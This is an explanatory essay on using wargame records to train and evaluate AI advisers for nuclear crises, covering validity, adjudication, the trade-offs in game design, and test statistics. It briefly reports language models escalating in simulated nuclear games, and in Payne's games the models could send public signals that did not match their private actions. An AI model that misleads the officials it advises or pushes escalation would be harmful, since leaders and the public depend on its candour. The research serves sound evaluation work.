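# Using wargame data to train and evaluate AI for unprecedented crisis decisions

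## What a wargame is and what data it produces

A wargame is an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and face consequences set by rules or a referee. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) notes that the word has no single agreed definition. It traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw a demonstration in 1824 and introduced the game to the army, and other countries soon copied it.

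Most definitions put human decisions at the centre. The one in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has three parts: people make decisions, something in the game works against them (an opponent, scarce resources, bad information), and they must respond to the consequences. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) sets out four elements: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution at Stanford, later began collecting old games for an archive and found that seminar discussions, board games, video games and military exercises had all been called wargames. She told the Hoover Institution in an interview that hers was "a beautiful academic definition" which did not match historical use.

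Researchers use wargames to study events that are rare or have never happened. For example, no two nuclear-armed states have exchanged nuclear strikes, and Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call this lack of evidence the "0-n problem". Anyone building or testing an AI to advise a government in such a crisis has the same problem, because there are no past cases to train it on or check its answers against. Wargames supply recorded decisions that can be used instead.

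### One game from briefing to debrief

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) includes the materials for a short game about a crisis between the United States and China, so one play is easy to follow from start to finish.

Play starts with a slide briefing on the scenario, which covers the situation, the players' roles and background information. The scenario is set in 2026, which was in the future when the designers wrote it. The United States has promised Taiwan a large package of missiles, China has rehearsed what looks like an invasion, and an American carrier group has sailed to the area around the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats crowd its ships. As a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, militia crews fire light weapons at a helicopter bringing it extra security staff. There are no reports of casualties, and the American commander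 does not return fire.

The players act as deputy cabinet officials and military commanders who must advise the president. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation, meaning a move to a more forceful or dangerous level of conflict. The 214 players had military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and played in 48 teams.

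In move one, the team must decide what to do with a new AI-enabled defence system that can choose targets and fire without a human. The players discuss it, write down the end state they want, and tick orders on a list of seven, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the commander fire on nearby Chinese vessels with any weapon. The designer varies some details between teams, called treatments, to see whether decisions change. One team reads that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, another 95–99%, and the crew has had either basic or thorough training, depending on the team.

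Move two opens three days later. Whatever the team recommended, a destroyer in the AI-enabled defence network has fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. In half the experimental conditions, Beijing then moves to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while in the other half it protests, announces exercises and calls for calm. The team ticks its responses on a longer list that includes diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations, calling up reserves and attack.

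Adjudication means deciding what each move achieves, and the designers of this game scripted it beforehand. In other games, an adjudicator decides during play. In the Sigma games of 1964, which some of the most senior officials of the Johnson administration played to think through Vietnam, a control team of regional and military experts decided how well the bombing was working and how the American public was reacting. Players can't influence events in this way when the outcomes are scripted, but an analyst knows that every team with the same treatment faced the same second move, and can compare their answers.

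Lamparth and colleagues surveyed their players before and after the game. Military games usually end with a "hot-wash", a led discussion of the game while players still remember it. NATO Allied Command Transformation also recommends a written exit survey, because quieter players and those working in a second language may get little chance to speak.

### Games for learning and games for analysis

A sponsor runs an analytic wargame to answer a question, ideally several times under controlled conditions so that analysts can compare the plays. An experiential wargame mainly gives its players experience to learn from. In a 1966 manual for the US Naval War College, Francis McHugh made the same distinction between giving commanders decision-making experience and giving them decision-making information. He advised designers to pick one as the main purpose.

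Other writers classify wargames differently. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes "learning" from "discovery" games but warns that the division is not rigid. Panda and Reddie further divide analytic games into exploratory ones, which look at a new problem, and ones built for repeated play. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) pairs "experimental" with analytical and "experiential" with educational, then describes a rival scheme that sorts games by whether they aim to understand a problem or address it, and by how mature the research is. *Models of Models* (2017) instead lists experiential and educational as separate purposes. A game's label is therefore a poor guide to its records. Ten senior officials who explore a new problem once and a hundred teams who play an identical game have both taken part in analytic wargames, but only the hundred teams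 produce results that researchers can compare.

The distinction between analytic and teaching games matters most to people who want to reuse the records. NATO's guidance for an analytic game calls for a data collection plan that links each objective to a research question and a way to answer it, such as a turn sheet or a survey. A teaching game needs much less data, mainly some sign that the players understood the lesson, so its files may not show what every team did or whether every team heard the same briefing.

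The meaning of a recorded decision also depends on what the player was trying to do. NATO's handbook calls a wargame "safe-to-fail", on the assumption that players still try to decide well. A student in a classroom game can order a strike just to see what happens without doing any harm, and probably learns something. But a dataset that presents that strike as a considered crisis decision contains an error.

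The same game can be used to collect data at one time and to teach at another. The Hoover Institution still offers teachers the facilitator's script, role handbooks and survey forms for its International Crisis Wargame, but it has stopped collecting data from the game, so new classroom sessions will not add to the published dataset.

### What one play leaves behind

That game is a good example of a full record. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used it in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to study whether cyber weapons make nuclear war more likely, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acts as the cabinet of "Our State", which has a nuclear-armed neighbour and a territorial dispute with it. Some teams learn that they can break into the neighbour's nuclear command network, some learn that the neighbour can break into theirs, some learn both, and some learn neither. The game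 has two scenarios, the second much closer to nuclear war, and takes about three hours.

For each scenario, the team fills in a response plan in which it explains its strategy in its own words, picks from sixteen listed actions, and ranks its objectives. Each player then completes a private survey of their opinions. For some sessions, the data also include facilitators' notes on the discussion that led to the team's choices.

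These layers of data can lead to different conclusions. In the second scenario, teams used nuclear weapons in 9% of games, and all of those teams had a cyber weapon of their own. In the surveys, some players whose teams had a vulnerability and no cyber weapon said they held back because they doubted that their nuclear forces would work at all. One "thought NC3 might be compromised", referring to the command, control and communications system for nuclear weapons. The ticked boxes alone make these teams look prudent, and an AI trained only on the boxes would learn that they held back without learning about the doubt behind it.

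This record lacks outcomes. The game has no opponent and no adjudication, and the designers told players that the second scenario did not depend on what they had done in the first. It is a borderline wargame on a strict reading of the NATO definition, which requires consequences. Schneider's later series, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, uses fixed adjudication.

When a record does include outcomes, they may reflect the control team's judgement. In the Sigma files, American bombing does little to defeat the Viet Cong because the control team judged that it would have little effect. Schneider thinks the team judged well, but an analyst should not treat that outcome as an observation, as they would the players' moves.

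Many games leave far less than this. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that stenographers took verbatim notes at the games of the 1960s, so readers can still sense the frustration of General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff. But from the 1980s on, most of what survives is the after-action report, a polished summary that omits the raw moves and the conversation. Sponsors pay for these reports, which tend to leave out remarks that would embarrass the sponsors. Such summaries are of little use for building a dataset.

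### People, models and written questions

Games between people produce data slowly. Schneider and colleagues needed twelve rounds in eleven locations, including Thailand, Norway and Argentina, to reach 115 teams. Because each team writes one plan per scenario, the sample size for most comparisons is the 115 teams, not the 580 players. That is large for a wargame but very small for a machine learning dataset.

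Language models offer a way around the shortage. A language model, or "model" for short, is an AI trained on large amounts of text that answers in text, and it can play at any time. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, compared with about 260,000 words in the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the models' output, because it all comes from three players and 21 games.

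Whether games between models count as wargames is disputed. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes play without human decision-makers as computer-assisted analysis. Hogan and Brennen concede that "simulated wargame" would be the correct term but mostly set the point aside. Panda and Reddie raise the more substantial objection that these games yield data on models, and that it is a category error to read them as a study of how people behave under pressure. Payne is more hopeful about their use for strategic analysis, provided that researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The objection matters less when testing an AI adviser, since the tester wants to observe the model's behaviour. It matters more in training, because an adviser trained on such games would learn the habits of other models from data that contain no human judgement.

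Experts can also write crisis scenarios and pose each one as a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 such questions, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote them. For each question, one specialist took a situation from the scholarly literature or an academic database of past crises, removed the details that identified the case, and called the deciding country "Actor A" so that real states could be substituted later. The other specialist and a third reviewer then checked the draft. Each escalation question offers five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using nuclear weapons.

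This is not strictly a wargame, because the respondent faces no opponent, makes no second move and sees no consequences. Researchers still use such questions for the same purpose, to find out what a decision-maker would choose in a crisis that nobody has been through. The format also let Jensen and colleagues change one detail at a time and ask again. They collected 380,560 responses from eight models, far more than any programme of human games could produce.

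### Training, evaluation and the missing answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it its fluency and most of its knowledge. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or on tasks where a program can score the result. Each round of this further training adjusts the model's internal settings to make answers like the favoured ones more likely. Evaluation does not change these settings. Testers ask the model questions, preferably ones that were not in its training data, and compare its replies with an answer key, the set of responses that the test counts as correct.

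Training and evaluation both work best with ground truth, a known correct answer or observed outcome against which to check a decision. Go has it because the rules settle who won, so a program can play against itself and learn from every result. A nuclear crisis has no comparable ground truth. If developers train a model to copy the players, it will learn what people do in games, including their mistakes. If they reward it for winning, it will learn whatever the adjudicator believes about war. Evaluation has the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no choice was best, and the 151 questions of Jensen and colleagues come with no correct answers. A tester can report what a model chooses, how consistently it does so, and how often it agrees with experts, who may be wrong themselves, but not whether the choice would have been right.

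Applying wargame results to a real crisis requires extrapolation, the step from behaviour in the game to behaviour or outcomes in the crisis. Suppose most teams in a seminar room hold fire, and a model given the same briefing does too. How much can we infer from this about what leaders would do, or what an adviser should tell them, when the ships and missiles are real?

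## Stating what the data are meant to prove

Wargame data support some inferences better than others. The International Crisis Wargame varied only who could hack whom, so its records are good evidence on whether a cyber weapon changes what players choose in that game. Some teams used nuclear weapons, but the scenario was set close to nuclear war, so their choices are poor evidence of how often a real cabinet would do the same.

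The records are the same in both cases, so a dataset can't be valid or invalid in itself. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a result. Whoever builds a dataset or test has to state the interpretation and use before anyone can check them.

### What wargamers mean by validity

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, treats knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help solve problems. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, borrows a scale from the wargamer John Hanley that sorts problems by how much is unknown. An engineer designing a bridge knows nearly everything that matters. A crew hunting a submarine doesn't know where it is but can calculate the odds. In a battle, the result also depends on what an opponent decides. Rubel puts much of warfare at the far end of the scale, among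 problems whose important elements people barely understand.

A game's lessons about such a problem are therefore conditional. Rubel calls them "indicative," meaning that a game can point to possibilities, and to causes and effects that might hold, but someone still has to judge whether they hold in the case at hand.

Pooling old games into a dataset can produce misleading results. Rubel describes a military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to those that came up more often. The system mostly captured the comments of senior experts, and because organisers kept inviting the same people, one person's pet theory could count several times. Counting events can also mislead. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, a type of small warship, are sunk. In one, the umpires were examining how useful the ship was, while in the other they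 sank ships on purpose to see how the command system handled reports of losses. A model trained on both records would learn that the ship is vulnerable, partly from losses that the umpires had invented.

Rubel advises attaching no significance to how often something happens across different games. Machine learning developers will find that hard to follow, since frequencies are much of what a model learns from. But Rubel accepts that researchers can get valid statistics from a simple game run many times, at least on how players command and communicate, because players really do these things during the game. The same reasoning applies to a language model, because its answers in a game are real even though the crisis is simulated.

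Murphy (2017), in *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, draws the limits differently from Rubel, rejecting the common belief that wargames can suggest hypotheses but not test them. Murphy also distinguishes training, which presumes that someone already knows the correct response, from education, which aims to develop habits of mind for situations without one. Developers who train a model to give a particular answer in a nuclear crisis also presume that someone knows the correct response.

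### Games that look valid

In October 2017, the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, brought together seventeen wargamers to work out what makes a game valid and useful. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the group's definitions. For a game to be valid, the sponsor's objectives must suit wargaming and drive the design, the players must follow the design, the reporting must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. For a game to be useful, participants should gain something from it, and people should act on its results in a way that observably affects national security. The group called these definitions "necessary but insufficient".

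Stephen Downes-Martin, the chair, counts the sponsor's acceptance towards usefulness, but another member, Gil Cardona of US European Command, calls the sponsor "the key vote in terms of validity".

These conditions concern how people ran the game and what they did with it afterwards. None requires the game to agree with real events, so a team could meet every condition and still be wrong about how the crisis would go. The omission is understandable, because a sponsor can check the process within weeks but might wait decades for the war. Acceptance is especially weak evidence. The group advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, without letting those preconceptions drive the design, and a sponsor will find such a game easier to accept.

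The most useful idea from Downes-Martin and colleagues is that the opposite of a valid and useful game is one that looks valid and misleads the decision-maker into poor decisions. An obviously bad game probably does less harm, because fewer people act on it. To find the warning signs, half the group listed ways to rig a game, such as leaving out a weapon that would spoil the result, putting a concept's advocates on the adjudication team, or cutting inconvenient moves from the report. The group also saw in wargaming three risk factors from David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly.

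Wargame data can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage", and a dataset can look much more convincing than a game. Someone who opens a spreadsheet of a hundred thousand crisis decisions, with an accuracy score at the bottom, can't see the briefings, players and umpires that shaped those decisions.

Peter Perla, who wrote a classic book on wargaming, distinguishes two kinds of validity in an essay for the working group. Process validity concerns the logic of the game, and product validity concerns whether its insights lead to predictions or behaviour that prove correct in the real world. Perla thinks product validity matters most. Repeating the game doesn't establish it, because even if every play ends the same way, analysts still have to find out why and connect the reason to something outside the game. Product validity is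 the test we would most like an AI adviser to pass, but nobody can run that test for a nuclear exchange.

Ellison and Shepherd (2025) argue in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?* that insights from a game are valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect how they understood the situation, whether or not those decisions succeed. Dice may settle the result, and many decisions are too tentative to mark right or wrong. They don't expect consistency either, since the same player may understand the same crisis differently another day. They admit one serious difficulty with this standard. Two players can make the same decision for quite different reasons, so the decision reveals little about either player's thinking. The standard suits a dataset intended to show how officials reason, but not one intended to show whether a blockade would work.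 It is also a good argument for recording players' discussions as well as their choices.

Perla and Ellison and Shepherd disagree less than they seem to, because they have different claims in mind. In another of the group's essays, Hanley finds two implicit questions in any discussion of a game's validity, "for what purpose" and "compared to what?"

### From an answer to a decision

Examination boards have a similar problem, because universities use a grade from a few tasks on one morning to predict years of work. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking an argument. The tester lists every inference and assumption needed to get from the answers to the proposed interpretation and use of the score, then looks for evidence on each.

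The argument has four inferences:

- **Scoring** goes from what someone did to a score or description that captures the important parts of it.
- **Generalisation** goes from performance on these tasks to performance on all the tasks that the test could have contained.
- **Extrapolation** goes from performance in the test to performance in real life.
- **Use** goes from that performance to a decision, such as admitting a student.

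*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that covers tests in simulated settings, lists the kinds of evidence each inference needs. Generalisation and extrapolation are the easiest inferences to confuse. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) separates the tasks an exam might reasonably have included, which Kane calls the "universe of generalisation", from the wider domain people want to know about. For a wargame, the first is all the scenarios the designers might have written, and the second is all the crises that might happen.

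The argument also needs a clear account of what the score measures. The standard treatment of this is by the psychologist Samuel Messick. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical ability or willingness to escalate. A test can miss its construct by being too narrow, which Messick called construct underrepresentation. A restraint score has this fault if the scenarios offer five levels of force but no way to open private talks. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he called construct-irrelevant variance. This happens if a model tends to pick whichever option comes first on the list.

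Messick also made the consequences of using a test part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it in a particular way. This is a good reason to argue the two separately. Even if a laboratory showed beyond doubt that a model threatens nuclear use less often than officials do, a government could still have good reasons not to let the president consult the model. Both arguments are still needed, because people usually build such a test to inform a decision.

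### Four claims about a model

Someone who says that a model did well in a wargame could mean that it chooses as experts do, that its choices are stable, that it would act in a real crisis as it did in the game, or that its advice would lead to better outcomes. Any one of these claims could be true of a model while the others are false.

To show that a model chooses as experts do, a tester needs experts' answers to the same scenarios and a measure of how much the experts disagree with each other. Comparing how often the model and the experts make each choice isn't enough, because those rates can match even when the two disagree on every scenario. This would happen if, out of 100 scenarios, the experts recommended force in 50 and the model recommended it only in the other 50.

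The easiest claim to test is that a model's choices are stable. The tester repeats the question, rewords the scenario or shuffles the options, and checks whether the choice stays the same. A pattern that persists through changes that should not matter is called a tendency. A tendency need not be good, since a model that recommends attack every time is also stable.

The claim about real crises needs evidence from conditions like those in which people would use the model. A game briefing is short, tidy and obviously an exercise. In a crisis, reports arrive over days and contradict one another, and officials argue back. A government could run the model alongside its staff during live exercises and minor incidents, without acting on its advice, and compare its recommendations with those it made in the game.

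Whether advice leads to better outcomes depends on the people who receive it as well as on the model. Leaders may ignore good advice or trust bad advice too much. A tester would have to compare decisions made with and without the model's advice, then find out which turned out better. No one has the information to do that last step for a nuclear crisis.

### One result, step by step

Suppose a tester presents a model with 200 crisis scenarios, once each, and it recommends a nuclear threat in 20 of them, or 10%. What else would be needed to base a decision about the model on this figure?

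The first source of uncertainty is scoring, because someone had to decide that those 20 answers were threats. "Use nuclear weapons" is clear enough, but readers could disagree about advice to put bombers on alert or to remind the other side of "all available capabilities". If a strict reading gives 12 threats and a generous one gives 28, the rate is anywhere from 6% to 14% before any other uncertainty is counted. The tester needs a written definition of a threat, readers trained to apply it, and a check on how they treat borderline cases. Multiple-choice answers avoid most of this work, but then the tester has to show that the options cover what an adviser might reasonably say.

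To generalise, the tester has to show that the rate would be similar for other scenarios of the same kind, other trained readers and other occasions. If the 200 scenarios are independent random draws from a well-defined set, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%. But scenario writers rarely produce scenarios that way. If the 200 are ten crises, each worded in twenty ways, all 20 threats might come from a single crisis, and the test covers at most ten distinct situations. The primer's list of evidence therefore includes a plan for sampling the tasks as well as the number of tasks.

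Asking each question only once also fails to show whether a model's threats depend on the scenario. A model that always threatens in 20 particular scenarios and never in the other 180 would produce the 10% figure, but a model that threatens at random one time in ten would also produce it, on average. Only the first model's threats might reflect a consistent view of when threats make sense, which an official could examine and reject. Repeating each scenario, say, 50 times would easily distinguish the two models.

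Extrapolation is harder, first because the 10% depends on the mix of scenarios. Real crises don't arrive in the proportions the designers chose, so even a model that behaved the same way in reality as in the game would not threaten nuclear use in 10% of real crises. The tester can fix this by reporting rates for each type of crisis, but then has to show that the game resembles real use in the ways that affect the model's answers. A good start is to ask, as Hanley does, whether the simulated world includes the actors who would affect the outcome, the choices they would have, and the information they would expect to see. Expert answers to the same scenarios need the same check, because Rubel reports that human players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake.

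The huge set of responses that Jensen and colleagues collected is strong evidence of how those models answer such questions, but another million responses of the same kind would add little evidence of how the models would behave in a war.

Finally, somebody has to decide what to do with the model, such as blocking it, retraining it to threaten less, or giving it to officials with a warning. The 10% figure can't settle this, because it doesn't show whether the threats were bad advice. Some people think a credible threat can prevent a war. If they are right, pushing the rate to zero could make the model's advice worse. The decision needs evidence on what officials do with the model's recommendations, how often they catch a bad one, and what advice they would have had without it. A decision to deploy the model would need something like a safety case, which is an engineering term for a written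 argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

### Why the right answer may be missing

People often say that crisis decisions have no ground truth. It may be missing for three different reasons, and the tester has different things to check in each case.

Even if an event has never happened, as with a nuclear exchange, a tester can check whether a model's advice is stable and how closely it agrees with expert opinion. Some parts of the problem have known answers, such as how long a missile takes to arrive or what a treaty requires. Some steps towards an exchange, such as troop mobilisations, ultimatums and misread warnings, have also happened many times, and a tester can ask a model to predict new ones before they occur. Predicting them well would make the model more credible in general, but it might still fail in a nuclear exchange.

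In other cases the event happened, but nobody observed the alternatives. In 1962 President Kennedy answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew them. Nobody knows what would have followed from the air strike that some advisers wanted, so the record can't show that the blockade was the best choice. A tester can ask a model to predict what leaders chose and what came next, but only for cases outside its training data, which surely includes the Cuban crisis. The observed result is also an unreliable guide to whether a decision was right. For Rubel, a "right" decision is one whose likely outcome benefits the decision-maker, and such a decision can still fail through bad luck, while a reckless one can succeed. Groups of similar cases can show which choices tend to work better, but leaders choose differently in different circumstances, and it is hard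 to separate the effect of the choice from that of the circumstances.

People may also disagree about which outcome is better. If a government gives up an island and avoids a war, historians could know everything that happened, and everything that would have happened otherwise, and still argue over whether it chose well. More data won't resolve this, but a tester can state whose priorities count and check whether the model follows them. For example, a tester could give a model the president's ranked priorities from the game by Lamparth and colleagues, reverse the order, and see whether its advice changes. People could also ask the model only for predictions and rank the outcomes themselves.

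All three problems can affect a single question. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat over a blockaded island, in a kind of crisis that has never occurred. If that crisis came and the other side backed down after a president made the threat, there would be one case on record. Analysts still wouldn't know whether a quieter message would have worked, and people would disagree about whether the island was worth the risk.

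## Choosing the kind of game and the number of plays

The kind of game and the number of plays depend on the claim the designer wants to support. One game may be enough to show how officials argue about a nuclear threat, if the right people play and someone takes good notes. Testing whether a new weapon makes such threats more common requires many teams to play the same game, and the designer will probably have to accept less distinguished players.

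Wargamers have argued for decades about which kind of game is better. In the 1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each built a political-military wargame. One division hoped to predict international politics with numbers, while the other wanted to understand how people use intuition and judgement. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the quantitative approach came to dominate during the Cold War.

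### The wargamer's trilemma

Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, argue that the designer of a research game has three conflicting aims. Analytical utility is how well the game isolates and measures the behaviour being studied. Contextual realism is how closely the game matches the real world. Player engagement is how absorbed the players become and how much they care about what happens. Improving one usually weakens another, a trade-off that Reddie and colleagues call "the wargamer's trilemma".

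Realism makes analysis harder because every realistic detail is another possible reason for a decision. If a team playing the United States holds back, the cause might be the weapon under study, an ally's position, or recent news. The International Crisis Wargame avoids much of this problem by using fictional states and a scripted opponent, but this means no live opponent responds to the players' moves.

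Players may still think of real countries when a game uses fictional ones. Schneider and colleagues asked their players whether they had thought of a particular country during the game, and 59% said yes, naming places as different as Crimea, Kuwait and North Korea. The answers followed no pattern that would have biased the results in one direction. The problem was worse in SIGNAL, an online nuclear game, where players treated a large country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although neither was labelled that way. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team made the final map look as unlike real borders as possible and avoided colouring any country red. A language model might also take "Actor A" to be a real state, so a tester should ask it which country the scenario brings to mind.

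Realism can also bore players. A real war involves rations, uniforms and camp layouts, but someone playing a head of state would soon lose interest if the game required decisions about them. In a game about cyber escalation, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano gave players briefing packets that imitate US National Security Council documents. Reddie and colleagues consider these packets realistic but less engaging. Each player received one of four versions, which differed in whether the crisis began with a cyber attack and whether the player could respond with one, so the designers could study both factors at once. More than 250 people played, from undergraduates to military officers, each representing a fictional state against a scripted rival.

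A game with very few decisions is the easiest to analyse, but players may not take it seriously. Island Intercept favours engagement over ease of analysis. Its players represent the United States and China in a crisis that starts with Taiwan. They choose from cards that describe cyber capabilities, the level of political permission each needs and its chance of success, and an umpire rolls dice to decide the results. Because they face live opponents, players have to deal with the consequences of each other's moves. But they may also play a caricature of Washington or Beijing, and the odds on the cards may influence their choices in ways that real odds would not. The designers use the game to prepare a survey experiment, which is easier to analyse.

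There is some evidence that engagement improves the data. Schneider and colleagues gave the same scenario to people in an online version of their wargame and to people in a survey, then checked whether they had understood it. In the wargame, 97.5% answered correctly, compared with 73% in the survey. Answers from people who have misread the scenario are not useful data on how people would decide in that crisis.

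The trilemma is a useful checklist, but Reddie and colleagues use their judgement to place games on it and acknowledge that it is a simplification. The aims can also support one another. The education site PolicyEd treats "enjoyable and believable" as a single quality of a good analytic game, since players who don't believe in a crisis have little reason to act as they would in a real one.

### Two nuclear games with very different results

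*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used SIGNAL to study "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield warheads and weapons that disable electronics. Supporters say these weapons deter attacks because an enemy will believe a threat to use them. Critics worry leaders will be too willing to use them.

Three players, called Green, Purple and Orange, compete over five rounds. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has none but starts with slightly better resources. All three score points for building infrastructure, controlling resources and not losing territory. At the start of each round, players put tokens on the map where they might act and lay cards face down. Opponents can see whether a card is nuclear, conventional or economic, but not exactly what it does, so players can threaten and bluff. They then play their cards one at a time, and software calculates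 the results from fixed rules.

In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had tailored weapons. The study counts 1,275 players, three for each game, but the design allowed people to play more than once. Some players came from a university laboratory and others from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that about a third of the game's players were unpaid members of the public.

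The published regression implies that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games, whether or not tailored ones were available. Adding tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2%, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. But the study could have missed a fairly large change in either direction. If the rate without tailored weapons is 73%, the 95% confidence interval for the rate with them runs from about 64% to 81%.

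The fixed length of the game may also have affected the result, because players can attack in the last round without fearing retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum left out that round, tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24%, though this increase could also be due to chance.

Reddie and Goldblum also gave similar scenarios to 208 people in a survey and got a much clearer result. With tailored weapons available, the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use rose from about a third to roughly six in ten, more than tripling the odds. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and no opponent could retaliate. When the researchers counted only each respondent's top recommendation, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A test that asks a language model written questions is more like the survey than the game, so its results may not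 carry over to situations where an opponent fights back.

In the International Crisis Wargame, no team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario, although 33% put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second scenario, where the neighbour has invaded and is considering a nuclear strike, 81% went on alert. Only 9% used nuclear weapons, and all of those teams could hack the neighbour's nuclear command network. Among teams with this ability, 21% used nuclear weapons when their own network was not vulnerable to hacking, and 11% did when it was.

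Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games and 9% of International Crisis Wargame games. The scenario can't fully explain the difference, since the teams in the International Crisis Wargame were already under invasion. SIGNAL's designers set the cost of nuclear cards close to that of other military cards and included no penalty or taboo, because a penalty would have biased the behaviour they wanted to study. SIGNAL's players also act alone and play for points. In the International Crisis Wargame, players had to persuade a team, and one who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached".

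Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, say that experimental wargames aim to find how behaviour changes when one condition changes, not to predict behaviour. That is a reasonable aim for an experiment, but a model trained on the records would also learn how often players chose each action overall. Models trained on two different games could therefore give very different advice, mostly because of how the designers wrote the rules.

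### Menus and free-form moves

A designer can give players a menu of actions or let them write their own. Menus make answers easy to count and compare, but they limit what players can say and may suggest actions that players would not have thought of.

The menu in the International Crisis Wargame has no option to let junior commanders or a machine launch nuclear weapons. Yet several teams that feared losing control of their weapons described such plans in their written answers. One team planned to tell its neighbour about "dead hand" orders, under which its forces would retaliate even if the leadership could not give the command. Schneider and colleagues consider these plans among the most worrying results of the game, and a dataset that recorded only menu choices would omit them.

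The same menu may also have influenced players. It lists a cyber attack on the enemy's nuclear command network, and in the second scenario just over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon for this attack still included it in their plans. Schneider and colleagues see this as a sign of overconfidence in cyber weapons. The menu may have given some teams the idea, but others built their whole written strategy around the attack, which is harder to attribute to the menu.

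Free-form moves take more work because, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, someone has to sort what players say or write into categories, and different readers may do this differently. They also make teams harder to compare, since two teams may describe the same blockade in very different words. Fixed moves needn't make a game shallow. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* uses chess as an example of strict rules that leave room for creativity.

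Nobody yet knows how much the format changes decisions in a crisis game. Reddie and colleagues raise the question without answering it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found less escalation among AI players than Payne did. But their games, unlike Payne's, had free-form moves and no set goals, and they can't tell which difference mattered. A designer could measure the effect of format in a given scenario by randomly assigning half the players to each format.

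It makes sense to start with a few free-form games and base the menu on the moves players make in them. The menu should include an "other" option with space to explain. If many players choose it, the menu is missing something important.

Long menus also need more data. Sixteen yes-or-no actions allow 65,536 different plans, so 115 teams can try only a tiny fraction of them. If the treatment has no effect and an analyst tests each of the sixteen actions separately at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 56%, assuming the tests are independent. Analysts should therefore name the main outcome before anyone plays.

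### The case for playing the same game many times

*Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) made an influential case for repeated games. It argued that researchers could use cheap game-design software and cloud computing to collect large sets of human decisions, which other researchers could then replicate. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that theory can't make up for the lack of past cases, because nuclear crises are too complicated to model from first principles.

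Their method is to have many people play the same game while software records what they do and the experimenters don't intervene. They assign players to treatments at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, temperament and knowledge, so a clear difference in their decisions probably comes from the treatment. Most seminar games can't provide this kind of evidence because, as Letchford and colleagues note, their organisers almost never repeat them with the same scenario and starting conditions.

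*Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), a letter to *Science*, objected that players who don't resemble senior policymakers tell us little about how policymakers would decide. The journal printed a reply alongside it. Lakkaraju and colleagues, four of whom also wrote the 2018 article, cite that reply when they call the difference between experts and others "an empirical question that should be tested rather than a limitation". They add that even if experts do behave differently, data from other people can still show the range of possible strategies.

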